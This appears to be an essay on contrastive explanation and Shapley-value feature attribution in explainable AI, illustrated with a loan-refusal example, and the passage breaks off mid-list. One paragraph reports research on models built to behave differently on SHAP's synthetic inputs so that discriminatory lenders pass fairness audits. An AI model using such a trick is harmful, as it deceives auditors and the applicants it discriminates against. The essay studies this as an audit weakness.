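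Lipton replies that many foils are compatible with the fact. Smith and Jones could both have contracted paresis, a late complication of syphilis. Only Smith did, and we can explain why he did rather than Jones by pointing out that only Smith had untreated syphilis. Smith's illness did not protect Jones, so the explanation can't work by showing that one outcome ruled out the other. Temple's reading also makes the choice of foil irrelevant when the outcomes do exclude each other. If Johnson won a race, whatever explained his victory over Christie would also explain his victory over Williams. But if the race was at high altitude and only Johnson and Williams run well there, the altitude explains why Johnson won rather than Christie, but not why he won rather than Williams.

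Miller also reports a more general reply. Answering "Why P and not Q?" requires explaining both P and not-Q, which is much more than people want when they ask "Why P rather than Q?" For a barn that burned down, it would mean listing every cause of the fire, including the oxygen, and then explaining why barns don't usually burn.

Lewis proposed explaining why P happened rather than Q by citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. For example, he visited Monash University in 1979 rather than Oxford because Monash invited him, and that invitation would not have caused a visit to Oxford. His wish to see good friends doesn't explain the choice, since he had friends in both places.

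This handles the altitude correctly, but Lipton found that it accepts too many causes as explanations. Suppose Oxford had also invited Lewis. The invitation from Monash still caused his visit and would not have caused a visit to Oxford, so it passes Lewis's test, but it no longer explains why he chose Monash. Applying the test to invitations in general, instead of the particular letter from Monash, would make it too strict. If Lewis only goes where he is invited, an invitation would also have been among the causes of a visit to Oxford, so the test would reject the Monash invitation even when it was the only one he received.

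Lipton's alternative is the Difference Condition. To explain why P rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event in the case where Q failed to occur. Lewis went to Monash rather than Oxford because only Monash invited him. Smith rather than Jones developed paresis because only Smith had syphilis. The condition compares two actual cases, as does John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which finds a cause by comparing a case where an effect occurs with a similar case where it does not.

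I think much depends on the word "corresponding", and Lipton admits that he has no full account of it. For example, Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that has nothing to do with why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Some contrasts also lack a second case. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, though there was no other thermometer in which it fell. Ana's question is like this, because the model processed her form once and refused it. Structural causal models help because we can rerun their equations with other values to produce the missing case.

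### Miller's definition of a contrastive cause

Miller bases his definition on Halpern and Pearl's notion of an actual cause, which is a set of facts without which the event would not have happened, with no irrelevant facts included. He uses Halpern's 2015 version, which allows some other variables to be held at their actual values during the test. A partial cause is any part of an actual cause. At Ana's lender, her low income and her missed payment are each an actual cause of the refusal. The stricter lender refuses anyone with either problem, so changing just one would not have helped her. In that case, the two together are the actual cause, and each is a partial cause.

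A contrastive cause is a pair. One half gives the actual values of some variables, and the other half gives alternative values for the same variables. For a hypothetical foil, the pair has to meet five conditions:

1. The actual values are a partial cause of the fact.
2. The foil did not occur.
3. There is some hypothetical situation, possible according to the model, in which the alternative values are a partial cause of the foil.
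4. The two halves have no value in common.
5. No larger pair meets the other four conditions.

Condition 4 is Miller's version of the Difference Condition. Condition 3 replaces Lipton's second actual case with an imagined one. It also excludes impossible foils, such as the label "octopus" for the arthropod program, so "spider rather than octopus" has no contrastive cause.

For Ana's refusal and the foil of approval, the conditions give two contrastive causes:

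- ⟨income = low, income = higher⟩
- ⟨missed payment = yes, missed payment = no⟩

Housing fails condition 1. The two inputs also can't be combined into one larger pair. Each is already an actual cause of the refusal by itself, so the two together are not part of any actual cause.

Miller proves that if we collect all the contrastive causes, leaving out any that conflict, and make every change they list, the foil occurs. Ana would get the loan with a higher income and no missed payment. But the theorem doesn't establish whether she needs to make all of the changes. The definition gives the same two pairs for both lenders, although Ana needs both changes at the stricter lender and either one is enough at her own. Miller informally describes a contrastive cause as the minimum number of changes that would make the foil true. His formal conditions don't guarantee that minimum, which is the most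 useful thing for Ana to know.

### Comparing Ana with an approved applicant

People also ask why two actual cases turned out differently. Ana might know that the model approved Dina, who has a higher income, a missed payment and a rented flat, and ask, "Why did it refuse me but approve Dina?" Miller calls this a bi-factual question, because both outcomes are facts. Dina's approval is a surrogate, a term from the philosopher Petri Ylikoski, rather than a foil.

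The definition is simpler because there is nothing to imagine:

1. The values in Ana's case are a partial cause of her refusal.
2. The values in Dina's case are a partial cause of her approval.
3. The two halves have no value in common.
4. No larger pair meets these conditions.

The only contrastive cause is ⟨income = low, income = higher⟩. Ana and Dina have both missed a payment, so that can't explain the difference. They also differ in housing, but housing caused neither result. If Ana compared herself with Erik, who has a low income, no missed payment and his own home, the answer would be the missed payment. Comparing Ana with a particular person therefore determines which of the two causes to mention, which using approval as the foil could not do.

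Lipton suggests that such comparisons are useful because the second case can stand in for one we can't observe. When we ask why Smith rather than Jones fell ill, we often want to know what made the difference for Smith, and Jones stands in for a healthy Smith. Jones is a good stand-in only if he resembles Smith in other ways, and the same goes for Dina and Ana. If a model has hundreds of inputs, two applicants picked at random might differ in most of them.

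The two cases can also involve different models. Suppose Ana's lender approved Carl, who has a low income and no missed payments, last year. The lender has since adopted the stricter rule, and this year it rejects an identical application from him. To cover such cases, Miller adds the model's functions to the definition, so the contrastive cause is the change of rule and includes none of Carl's inputs. The extended definition can also explain why two cases had the same outcome when someone expected them to differ.

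Miller knew of no earlier work in explainable AI that addressed bi-factual questions, though there seems to be demand for answers to them. He cites a study of clinicians using AI-assisted diagnosis in intensive care, some of whom wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis. He also criticizes many systems that answer "why not?" questions for giving one complete explanation of the fact and another of the foil, which leaves the user to find the difference.

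### From causes to explanations

A cause explains an event to someone only if it tells them something new. Halpern and Pearl represent what a person knows by the set of situations the person considers possible. In their original 2005 definition, an explanation of an event has to satisfy four conditions: the person is certain that the event happened; the cited facts are a cause of it in every situation the person considers possible where those facts hold; the cited facts include nothing unnecessary; and the person doesn't yet know whether they hold.

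Miller carries each condition over to pairs:

1. The explainee accepts that the fact occurred and the foil did not.
2. In every situation she considers possible where the actual values hold, the pair is a contrastive cause. (Miller uses a weaker kind of cause here, which may contain unnecessary facts.)
3. The pair contains nothing unnecessary.
4. She is unsure about both halves. She doesn't know whether the actual values hold, or whether the alternative values would hold in some hypothetical situation.

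For example, the arthropod program returns "unknown" for a spider that has lost a leg. An ordinary explanation is that the animal has seven legs. The contrastive explanation for "unknown rather than spider" is ⟨7 legs, 8 legs⟩, from which the user also learns that the program would have needed eight legs to return "spider". The conditions for bi-factual questions are similar, but each case has its own set of possible situations.

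The definition has an odd consequence in Ana's case. Suppose she knows the lender's rule and that she owns her home. Once she accepts that the model refused her, she can deduce that her form shows a low income and a missed payment. Only one situation remains possible, so condition 4 fails and nothing counts as an explanation for her under the definition. Miller accepts this result in a similar example about a planning program, on the grounds that someone who can work out the answer doesn't need to be told.

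Most applicants don't know the rule. Miller's more general definition covers them, because it applies when the explainee may be uncertain about the model as well as the inputs. The explanation then also includes a formula that describes the relevant part of the model. Ana's explanation could combine the formula "we refuse applicants who have both a low income and a missed payment" with the missed payment on her file and, as the alternative, no missed payment. If she already knows everything on her form, only the formula is new to her.

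### A forest fire

McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, point out that the 2005 definition of explanation gives strange results in many standard examples and that Halpern has since replaced it. Miller's definition inherits the problem and can make it worse.

In one example, a forest burns if lightning strikes, or if somebody drops a match where benzine has spilled. An investigator knows that lightning struck. She doesn't know whether there was a match or benzine, but she knows that if there was a match, there was benzine too. That leaves three possibilities: neither, only benzine, or both.

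Under the original definition, the lightning doesn't explain the fire, although we would expect it to. If there was a match as well as benzine, the forest would have burned without the lightning, so the lightning fails the "would not have happened" test in that situation. Adding "and nobody dropped a match" rules that situation out, so "lightning struck and nobody dropped a match" counts as an explanation under the definition, even though the missing match did nothing to start the fire.

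Under Miller's definition, an explanation of why the forest burned rather than not burning pairs part of an explanation of the fire with part of an explanation of why there is no fire in some hypothetical situation (the foil). The two parts must give the same variable different values. "Nobody dropped a match" can be part of an explanation of the fire. In a hypothetical situation with no lightning and no benzine, "somebody dropped a match, but there was no benzine" counts as an explanation of why nothing burned. Pairing the two match values gives ⟨no match, match⟩, as if the forest burned because nobody dropped a match. McAreavey and Liu fairly call this "seemingly nonsensical".

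Their repair is to keep Miller's structure and replace the part underneath. They restate his definition so that it works with any definition of ordinary explanation:

1. The actual values are part of an explanation of the fact.
2. In some hypothetical situation, the alternative values are part of an explanation of the foil.
3. Every value differs between the two halves.
4. No larger pair meets these conditions.

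They then substitute two newer definitions. Under Halpern's definition, the cited facts must be enough to bring about the event in every situation the person considers possible, and at least one of them must be part of an actual cause. The person no longer has to be certain of the event beforehand. For the forest fire, this gives the pairs ⟨match, no match⟩ and ⟨lightning, no lightning⟩ but no longer gives ⟨no match, match⟩.

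The other replacement is by the philosopher Jan Borner. He objects that Halpern's version accepts the match without the benzine because the investigator could infer the benzine herself, which leaves people to work out part of the explanation on their own. Borner's definition separates explanations the investigator can't yet confirm, such as ⟨match, no match⟩ and ⟨benzine, no benzine⟩, from those she already knows to be true, such as ⟨lightning, no lightning⟩. Both replacements still allow the fire to explain itself, as ⟨fire, no fire⟩.

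Halpern's version also handles Ana's case better. Suppose that before the decision she knows the rule and her low income, but not whether her file records a missed payment. A missed payment would be enough for a refusal in every situation she considers possible, so the definition gives ⟨missed payment, no missed payment⟩. It classifies this explanation as trivial, because she can infer the missed payment from the refusal, but it does find one. I think the contrastive part of Miller's definition is sound and the difficulty is in defining an ordinary explanation.

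### Sufficient sets and contrastive sets

Neither the original definition nor the repairs fix the problem that Ana gets the same two contrastive causes from both lenders. A different approach, which works with sets of inputs and not with causes, does tell them apart. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*, define two kinds of set for a given form and prediction:

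- A sufficient set is a minimal set of entries that guarantees the prediction, whatever the other entries are. It answers "why P?"
- A contrastive set is a minimal set of entries that, if we are free to change them and keep the rest, allows a different prediction. It answers "why not something other than P?"

| Lender | Sufficient sets for Ana's refusal | Contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's (refuses if both apply) | {low income, missed payment} | {low income} and {missed payment} |
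| Stricter (refuses if either applies) | {low income} and {missed payment} | {low income, missed payment} |

The contents of the two columns swap from one lender to the other, which is an instance of a general theorem. Every sufficient set is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive sets, meaning that it contains at least one entry from each of them and no unnecessary entries. The converse also holds. A sufficient set must share an entry with every contrastive set, because otherwise we could change the prediction by altering only the entries in a contrastive set. The sufficient set would then fail to guarantee the prediction, even though none of its entries had changed.

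So anyone who has all the contrastive sets can calculate all the sufficient sets, and vice versa. This can catch mistakes. The paper's running example is a model that predicts whether someone will read or skip a book. It predicts "read" for a short book if the thread is new or the author is known, and "skip" for every other book. For a short book in a new thread by a known author, Ignatiev and colleagues list {short, new thread} as the only sufficient set. But the contrastive sets, {short} and {new thread, known author}, have a second minimal hitting set, {short, known author}. This set is also sufficient, because the model predicts "read" for any short book by a known author.

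The theorem applies only when the foil is "anything else". For example, a lender might refuse applicants who have both a low income and a missed payment, offer a small loan to those with just one of these, and offer a full loan to everyone else. Ana's refusal has the same sufficient and contrastive sets as before. But to get a full loan she would have to change both entries, so the contrastive set for that foil is {low income, missed payment}. Its minimal hitting sets are {low income} and {missed payment}, and neither guarantees a refusal. Each guarantees only that she won't get a full loan. This fits Lipton's point against Temple that explaining why Q didn't happen is not the same as explaining why P did.

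Ignatiev and colleagues list every sufficient set and every contrastive set for predictions by tree ensembles on six datasets. On German credit data, which has 1,000 applicants, a prediction had on average 59 sufficient sets averaging 7.5 entries and 67 contrastive sets averaging 3.6. The calculation took 17 seconds per applicant on average and over three minutes at worst. Contrastive sets were smaller on all six datasets, and Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that users may prefer them for this reason. That is plausible, but they didn't test it with users, and someone still has to choose among the contrastive sets for each prediction.

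### When nobody states the foil

Ana asked only why the model refused her, without naming an alternative. Hilton (1991), in *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation*, holds that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". Van Bouwel and Weber argue that this is too strong, but even if they are right, an explainer often has to work out what the questioner expected.

Miller gives the example "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The foil could be that she left it closed, that she opened the window, or that Michael opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is a closed door, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well.

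An unstated foil can always be treated as "not P", but the explanation then loses the advantage of a contrast. According to Miller, Lipton showed that answering "why P rather than not-P?" amounts to giving all the causes of P. The model Ana's lender uses is so small that this means two causes, and mentioning both does no harm, but with a large model it could mean dozens.

A system can instead ask the user for the foil. The medical expert system MYCIN already let users state it outright in questions such as "Why didn't you do X?" When asking isn't practical, Miller suggests inferring the foil from what would normally have happened, or from the user's gaze and gestures. Lipton's remark that a sensible fact and foil have largely similar histories can also help identify the foil. For Elizabeth, turning on the air conditioning is a likelier foil than taking a trip to the seaside, since it requires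 fewer changes to the story.

Even when a model's only alternative to a refusal is an approval, Ana may be comparing herself with Dina, or with her own application from last year, before the missed payment. Her income explains the difference in the first case, and the missed payment explains it in the second. If the explainer guesses the wrong comparison, the explanation will be true but won't answer her question. If the bank can't tell which comparison she has in mind, asking her takes little effort and is probably more reliable than inferring it from her gaze.

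## Feature attribution: how credit is shared among correlated inputs

If the bank doesn't know which comparison Ana has in mind, it can compare her with the average applicant. If a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, the model's average prediction is 0.10 and its prediction for Ana is 1. A feature attribution divides the difference of 0.90 among her three inputs.

The bank can calculate these shares by association or by intervention, so attribution shows how the two differ within a single method. They give different results for Ana's house, and researchers disagree about which is right.

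### Shapley values

The usual way to divide the difference is the Shapley value, the average effect of adding an input over every possible order. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing out what a group of players earn together. Here the players are the inputs, and each one's effect is how far it moves the average prediction. For input i, the value is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)].

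The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the average prediction given only the values of the inputs in S. The factor in front is the fraction of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

This is the only way of dividing the whole total that meets three conditions. Players whose contributions are always equal get equal shares, a player who never contributes gets nothing, and each player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of their shares in the separate games. But these conditions don't determine v(S). The lender's model needs a value for every input, so someone has to decide what values to use for the inputs outside S.

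### Two ways to fill in the blanks

The conditional version averages the prediction over the applicants who share the known entries. If we know only that Ana owns her home, v is the refusal rate among homeowners, 4.5%. The interventional version, which some researchers call marginal, sets the known entries and draws the others from the whole population. If we write "owns" on everyone's form, the refusal rate stays at 10%, so v is 10%.

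| Entries in S | Conditional v(S) | Interventional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Income | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Missed payment | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Housing | 0.045 | 0.10 |
| Income and missed payment | 1 | 1 |
| Income and housing | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Missed payment and housing | 0.182 | 0.40 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only in the rows where S includes housing but not income. In those rows, the conditional version uses housing to estimate the missing income.

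There are six orders in which to add the three inputs. For housing, the conditional version gives:

- Housing first (two orders): 0.045 − 0.10 = −0.055.
- Missed payment, then housing, then income (one order): 0.182 − 0.40 = −0.218.
- Income somewhere before housing (three orders): 0, because the house adds no information once we know the income.

The average is (2 × −0.055 − 0.218) / 6, or about −0.055. In the interventional version, each of these steps is zero. The same procedure gives the other shares.

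| Input | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.457 | 0.375 |
| Missed payment | 0.498 | 0.525 |
| Owns a home | −0.055 | 0 |
| Total | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Owning a house gets a negative share because owners tend to have higher incomes, which is also why it has a negative weight of evidence. Income gets more credit in the conditional version partly because its share has to offset the negative share from owning a house, which had made a refusal look less likely.

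At the branch where 55% of people at every income level own a home, both versions give 0.375, 0.525 and 0. In their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) state the general rule that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent.

### An input the model never uses

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the interventional version is the right one. They hold that an attribution should describe how the inputs affect the output, and that an algorithm's inputs are the causes of its output. They distinguish the facts about a person from the values entered into the program. A low income may well cause people to rent, but changing the income entry in the program does not change the housing entry. Averaging over applicants who share an entry therefore does not isolate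 that entry's effect, because the other entries change too.

In their example, a model returns its first input and ignores its second, but the two inputs are always equal in the data, each being 0 or 1 half the time. If both are 1, the prediction is 1 and the average is one half. The conditional version gives each input a quarter, so the input the model ignores gets as much credit as the one it uses. Sundararajan and Najmi had raised the same objection in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019). The equal split doesn't violate the condition that a player who never contributes gets nothing, because that condition applies to v and not to the model, and in the conditional version v changes when we learn the second input.

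Lundberg and Lee popularised Shapley values in machine learning in 2017 with the SHAP package. They defined the values conditionally, but conditional values are hard to compute, so the package approximated them by treating the inputs as independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the package should have been computing this approximation anyway, and that researchers made it worse when they tried to bring it closer to the conditional values.

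They also compared the two versions on linear models, taking the correct attribution of an input to be its coefficient times its distance from its mean. The interventional values came much closer to this standard, but it is exactly what the interventional version computes for a linear model. Someone who prefers the conditional version would reject the standard, so the experiment adds little to the argument.

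Even the interventional numbers depend on the population. The lender's rule treats a low income and a missed payment alike, but the missed payment gets 0.525 and the low income gets 0.375. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this inequality as a fault. Janzing and colleagues reply that a value further from its average should get more credit for an unusual prediction, and missed payments are rarer than low incomes. The gap disappears if we compare Ana's form with a single form that has neither problem. Fernández-Loría and colleagues made this kind of comparison and got 0.5 for each.

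### Applicants who could not exist

The objection to the interventional version is that it averages over invented application forms, some of which describe people who could not exist. Suppose a lender records each applicant's age and years in their current job. If we set the age to 20 and draw the years in the job independently, some forms will describe a 20-year-old who has held the same job for 30 years. No such person appears in the training data, so the model's output may be more or less arbitrary, but it still goes into the average. The premise of this objection is that an explanation of a prediction about a real applicant should depend only on the model's outputs for applicants who could exist.

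Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) report in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that this weakness can hide discrimination. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the impossible cases that one version of SHAP generates. The attributions made these models look fair, so an auditor who relied on them could have cleared a lender whose model discriminated illegally.

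None of this affects Ana, because the lender has real applicants with every combination of the three entries. Janzing and colleagues could also answer that the model does return an output for the impossible 20-year-old, so the average accurately describes the model. That is correct, but the average describes more than how the model treats real applicants.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22" because the conditional version also has problems. It requires estimating how the inputs are distributed given every subset of them, and with d inputs there are 2^d subsets. Its results also depend on which inputs we include. If we leave housing out of Ana's explanation, her income's conditional share falls from 0.457 to 0.375, even though the model doesn't use housing.

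Adding an exact copy of an input has a similar effect. Suppose the form has a second income box that always matches the first, and we again leave out housing. The two income boxes get 0.15 each, or 0.30 together, and the missed payment's credit rises from 0.525 to 0.60. Income loses credit because the missed payment changes the prediction more once we know the income is low, and it now comes after at least one income box in two thirds of the orders instead of half. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore reach different results if only one also counted an input that perfectly matched a sensitive one.

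### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on what the attribution is for. Their two examples are an applicant who wants to know what a bank's model did and a biologist who wants to know which genes affect a disease.

For the applicant's case, they trained a model on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict who would default. They ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value, then replaced them with their averages one at a time in ranked order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. Some of this advantage was guaranteed because the model was linear on the scale they measured, so an input's interventional value is exactly how much the score changes when that input moves to its average. Still, the experiment shows that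 the versions can differ greatly on real loan data.

For the biologist's case, the researchers used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a model that tends to put weight on one gene from each correlated group and none on the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. When the model puts weight on the wrong gene in a group, conditional values still give some credit to the right one. But they also credit genes in the group that have no effect, so the ranking gives candidates for laboratory testing rather than known causes. The researchers got similar results by using interventional values with a model that spreads weight across correlated genes. That took seconds, whereas the main step of the conditional calculation took six hours.

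A third example shows how giving credit to an unused input can be useful. Chen and colleagues used a survey of 25,535 people to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not in the model, but it got conditional credit because it is correlated with inputs that were. If the omitted input were ethnicity, an auditor could take the same result as a warning that the model might be using a stand-in for it. Chen and colleagues note that checking the correlations directly would also reveal this.

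The conditional value, −0.055, measures how much, on average, learning that Ana owns her home changes the output we expect from the model. The interventional value, zero, measures how much, on average, entering "owns" on the form changes the model's output. Ana wants to know what the model did with her form, so she needs the interventional value, which Chen and colleagues also recommend for most uses of explainable AI. Someone who wants to know how homeowners fare at this bank needs the conditional value. The remaining practical difficulty for Ana's question is how to avoid judging the model by its outputs for people who couldn't exist.

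### Adding causal order

Frye and colleagues proposed a compromise that keeps the conditional averages but counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. In the equations for Ana's lender, income affects housing, so only three of the six orders remain. The house then gets zero credit, the income 0.30 and the missed payment 0.60. This removes the credit for the unused input without relying on invented applicants.

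However, the result depends on getting the causal order right. Someone who believed that owning a home raises income would keep the other three orders, and the house would get −0.109, twice its original share. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation. The restriction also doesn't help the interventional version, which treats the inputs as independent. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) notes that this breaks the relationships on which a causal order would be based.

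### The dispute in 2026

In practice, software defaults largely determine whether users get interventional or conditional values. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used version for tree models, compute interventional values by default. It repeats the objection that this can exaggerate the importance of correlated inputs. It also finds that neither of two current packages for estimating conditional values provides confidence intervals with proven coverage, so users can't tell how far off the estimates might be.

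Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. They want researchers to report those assumptions with every attribution. This is sensible advice, but the choice is often more than a matter of preference, because one method often answers a specific question better than the other.

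Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether the choice of Shapley value matters to the people who use it. Thirty-seven participants, including professional fraud analysts, judged whether cases were risky in a total of 3,735 reviews. They saw a model's score with one of eight kinds of Shapley value or with no explanation. None of the eight reliably made their decisions more accurate. Conditional values raised the odds of a more confident answer by 58% compared with no explanation. Participants found explanations clearest with a variant of interventional values in which the left-out inputs are drawn separately from one another.

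The participants' extra confidence is worrying because they were no more accurate. But they were judging the cases rather than the model, so the study doesn't show which version would best help someone like Ana understand what a model did with her form.

### From credit to change

Ana cannot work out what to do from either version. Kumar and colleagues observe that Shapley values give a contrastive explanation of why the model made this prediction rather than the average one. The average is a strange foil for Ana because the model only approves or refuses people and never returns 0.10. The size of a feature's share is also a poor guide to action. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a model scores people by 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0. Someone with x = 1 gets the highest possible score, 2, and since the average score is 0, x gets a credit of +2. Any change to x would lower that person's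 score, though they might conclude from the credit that raising x further would help.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an input can also get credit when it is irrelevant to the prediction. Carl has a low income and no missed payments. The stricter lender refuses him because it refuses everyone with a low income, so his payment record makes no difference. Yet the record's interventional share is −0.075, because a clean record would have lowered the chance of refusal if his income had been unknown. The paper calls such credit incorrect and proposes measuring importance with contrastive explanations instead. The −0.075 is a correct answer to the question about averages, but it does not mean that Carl's record affected his own refusal.

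Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, connect attributions and counterfactuals through the idea of a sufficient condition. They define the sufficiency of a condition c for an outcome y as P(y|c), the probability of the outcome when the condition holds. Each v(S) in Ana's table is therefore the sufficiency of some of her entries for a refusal. Her low income has a sufficiency of 0.25, and together with the missed payment it has a sufficiency of 1. They draw two conclusions:

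- An input's Shapley value is the average amount by which it raises the sufficiency of the other inputs for the actual prediction.
- A counterfactual explanation is the cheapest change that is sufficient, up to a chosen probability, for a different prediction.

So an attribution averages over every set of entries, while a counterfactual picks out one change that works.

Watson and colleagues define necessity as P(c|y), the share of cases with outcome y in which condition c holds. Among refused applicants, this share is 1 for a low income and for a missed payment, and 0.25 for owning a home. Pearl defines necessity differently, by whether the refusal would have happened without the low income. Watson and colleagues would call this the sufficiency of a higher income for an approval.

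Watson and colleagues' framework doesn't settle the dispute about blanks, because the user still has to choose the distribution for calculating the probabilities. If that distribution is the bank's records, a refusal letter is both perfectly sufficient and perfectly necessary for a refusal. The framework is deliberately flexible, and its definitions allow both causal and non-causal readings.

They also tested a search procedure based on these definitions against SHAP. For 50 applicants in the German credit data, they compared SHAP's highest-ranked inputs with the most sufficient set of the same size that the procedure found. The procedure's sets were more sufficient at every size from one to nine inputs. This shows that the inputs with the most credit are not always the ones that best guarantee the prediction, although a procedure that searches for sufficiency would be expected to do better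 on this measure.

### Credit by imagining a twin

Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, build counterfactuals into the attribution. They object to dividing credit equally between inputs that always match. If one video on a platform is an unauthorised copy of another, the creator of the original should get all the credit. The data alone can't show which video is the original, so their measure starts from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which.

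The idea comes from studies of twins. To measure how much genes matter to height, imagine giving each person a twin who grows up in exactly the same environment but has a fresh random draw of genes. The more the twins' heights differ, the more the genes explain. The measure is

Var(Y − Y′) / (2 Var(Y)),

where Y is the person's outcome and Y′ is the twin's. For other variables, Gao and Zhao redraw only the part that the variable's causes leave undetermined, such as U₁ and U₂ in the loan equations. Everything downstream then changes accordingly.

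The measure describes how predictions vary across all applicants, not why the model refused Ana. At her lender, two applicants picked at random get different predictions 18% of the time. Redrawing U₁, and with it income, changes the prediction for 12% of applicants, so income explains two thirds of the variation. Redrawing the missed payment changes it for 15%, so the missed payment explains five sixths. The two shares sum to more than 1 because half of the variation comes from the combination of the two inputs and counts towards both. Redrawing U₂ changes housing but no predictions, so housing explains none of the variation.

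Suppose instead that owning a home affected income, with the bank's records unchanged. Redrawing housing would then change some people's incomes, and therefore their predictions. If everyone who would have a low income as an owner would also have one as a renter, housing explains a third of the variation. If none of them would, it explains seven twelfths. The records are consistent with both possibilities, just as they were with both answers to whether Ana would own a home if she earned more. Gao and Zhao acknowledge the problem and get a single answer by assuming, in effect, that people keep their rank when circumstances change.

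They applied the measure to the incomes of American adults in 1994 and 2018. Sex, race and education together explained between 10% and 15% of the variation in most age groups. Sex explained between 1.3% and 9.3%, with lower figures for younger people and for 2018. The Shapley value of sex depended more than their measure did on which other factors they included. However, two other ways of estimating their measure gave considerably different results. No experiment can settle which estimate is right, because nobody can rerun the American labour market with people's sex changed.

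## Explaining the prediction and explaining the world

Anyone with access to a lender's model can rerun it with one input changed, which nobody can do with a labour market. A bank can therefore be certain that its model rejected Ana's loan application because of a missed payment, without knowing whether missed payments make anyone less likely to repay.

### Four things to explain

Freiesleben classifies explanations by whether they are about the model or the phenomenon (the part of the world the model represents), and by whether they are associative or causal. Each combination requires its own methods.

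| | Associative | Causal |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Does the model refuse fewer homeowners than renters? Method: conditional Shapley values | Would the model have approved Ana without a missed payment on her form? Method: counterfactual explanation |
| The phenomenon | Do people who have missed a payment default more often? Method: conditional partial dependence plot | Would Ana be less likely to default if she paid off her debts? Method: improvement-focused recourse |

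A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes when we give everyone the same value for one input and vary that value, so it describes causes within the model. The conditional version averages the predictions over the people who actually have each value. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, use the conditional version to learn about the world. If a model correctly estimates the risk of default from the whole form, its average estimate among people with a missed payment equals the share of those people who default.

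Freiesleben illustrates the four cells with a model that predicts strokes. A physician who disagrees with a prediction wants to know which inputs the model focused on (associative, model). An insurer wants to know whether customers could manipulate the model's predictions (causal, model). A scientist looks for unknown predictors of stroke (associative, phenomenon), and a patient wants to lower their risk (causal, phenomenon).

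The physician seems to be in the wrong cell, because an associative explanation can attribute a prediction to inputs that the model ignores, as with Ana's house. Finding out which inputs the model used requires a causal explanation of the model.

### A clean record and a lower risk

Suppose that 400 of the lender's 2,000 applicants have heavy debts, which the form doesn't record. Three quarters of them have missed a payment, compared with one in eight of the others, so the total is still 500. Heavy debts also raise the risk of default from 5% to 40%. Missing a payment has no effect on that risk and, to keep the figures simple, neither do income and housing.

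Of the 500 applicants with a missed payment, 300 have heavy debts, and 130 of the 500 (26%) would default on a loan. Of the 1,500 with a clean record, 110 (7.3%) would default. The record is therefore a useful predictor. But 240 of the 2,000 applicants (12%) would default whether a clerk deleted every missed payment or added one to every file.

Ana has heavy debts. Her options look like this:

| What Ana does | Model's prediction | Her risk of default |
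|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Refuse | 40% |
| Persuades her creditor to delete the missed payment | Approve | 40% |
| Pays off her debts | Refuse | 5% |
| Both | Approve | 5% |

A bank can truthfully tell Ana that the model would have approved her if her file had shown no missed payment, but it would be false to say that she would then have been less likely to default. People with clean records default less often because fewer of them have heavy debts, and deleting an entry from Ana's file doesn't reduce what she owes. Similarly, a stroke model might have predicted a low risk for a patient if their body mass index had been lower, whether or not losing weight would protect that patient.

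Paying off Ana's debts now would leave last year's missed payment on file, but if she had been free of debt last year, she might never have missed it. Suppose each person's luck is a random number between 0 and 1, and people miss a payment when it falls below 0.75 with heavy debts or below 0.125 without them. Ana had heavy debts and missed a payment, so her number was below 0.75, and the chance that it was also below 0.125 is one in six. Without the debts, she would probably have kept a clean record and got the loan. Her debts are therefore part of a good explanation of the refusal, although paying them off now won't reverse it.

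### From changing inputs to taking action

Recourse is what a person can do to get a better decision from a model. One approach is to find the smallest change to the person's inputs that would result in approval, and advise the person to make that change. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show that this can be bad advice when one input affects another.

In their example, an applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender adds the salary to five times the savings and approves totals that reach $225,000. This applicant's total is $200,000, so a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000 would be enough. But suppose that people in this world save 30% of their salary. The effect of a $10,000 rise then takes three steps to work out:

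1. Abduction: 30% of the current salary is $22,500, so the other $2,500 in savings came from elsewhere.
2. Action: set the salary to $85,000.
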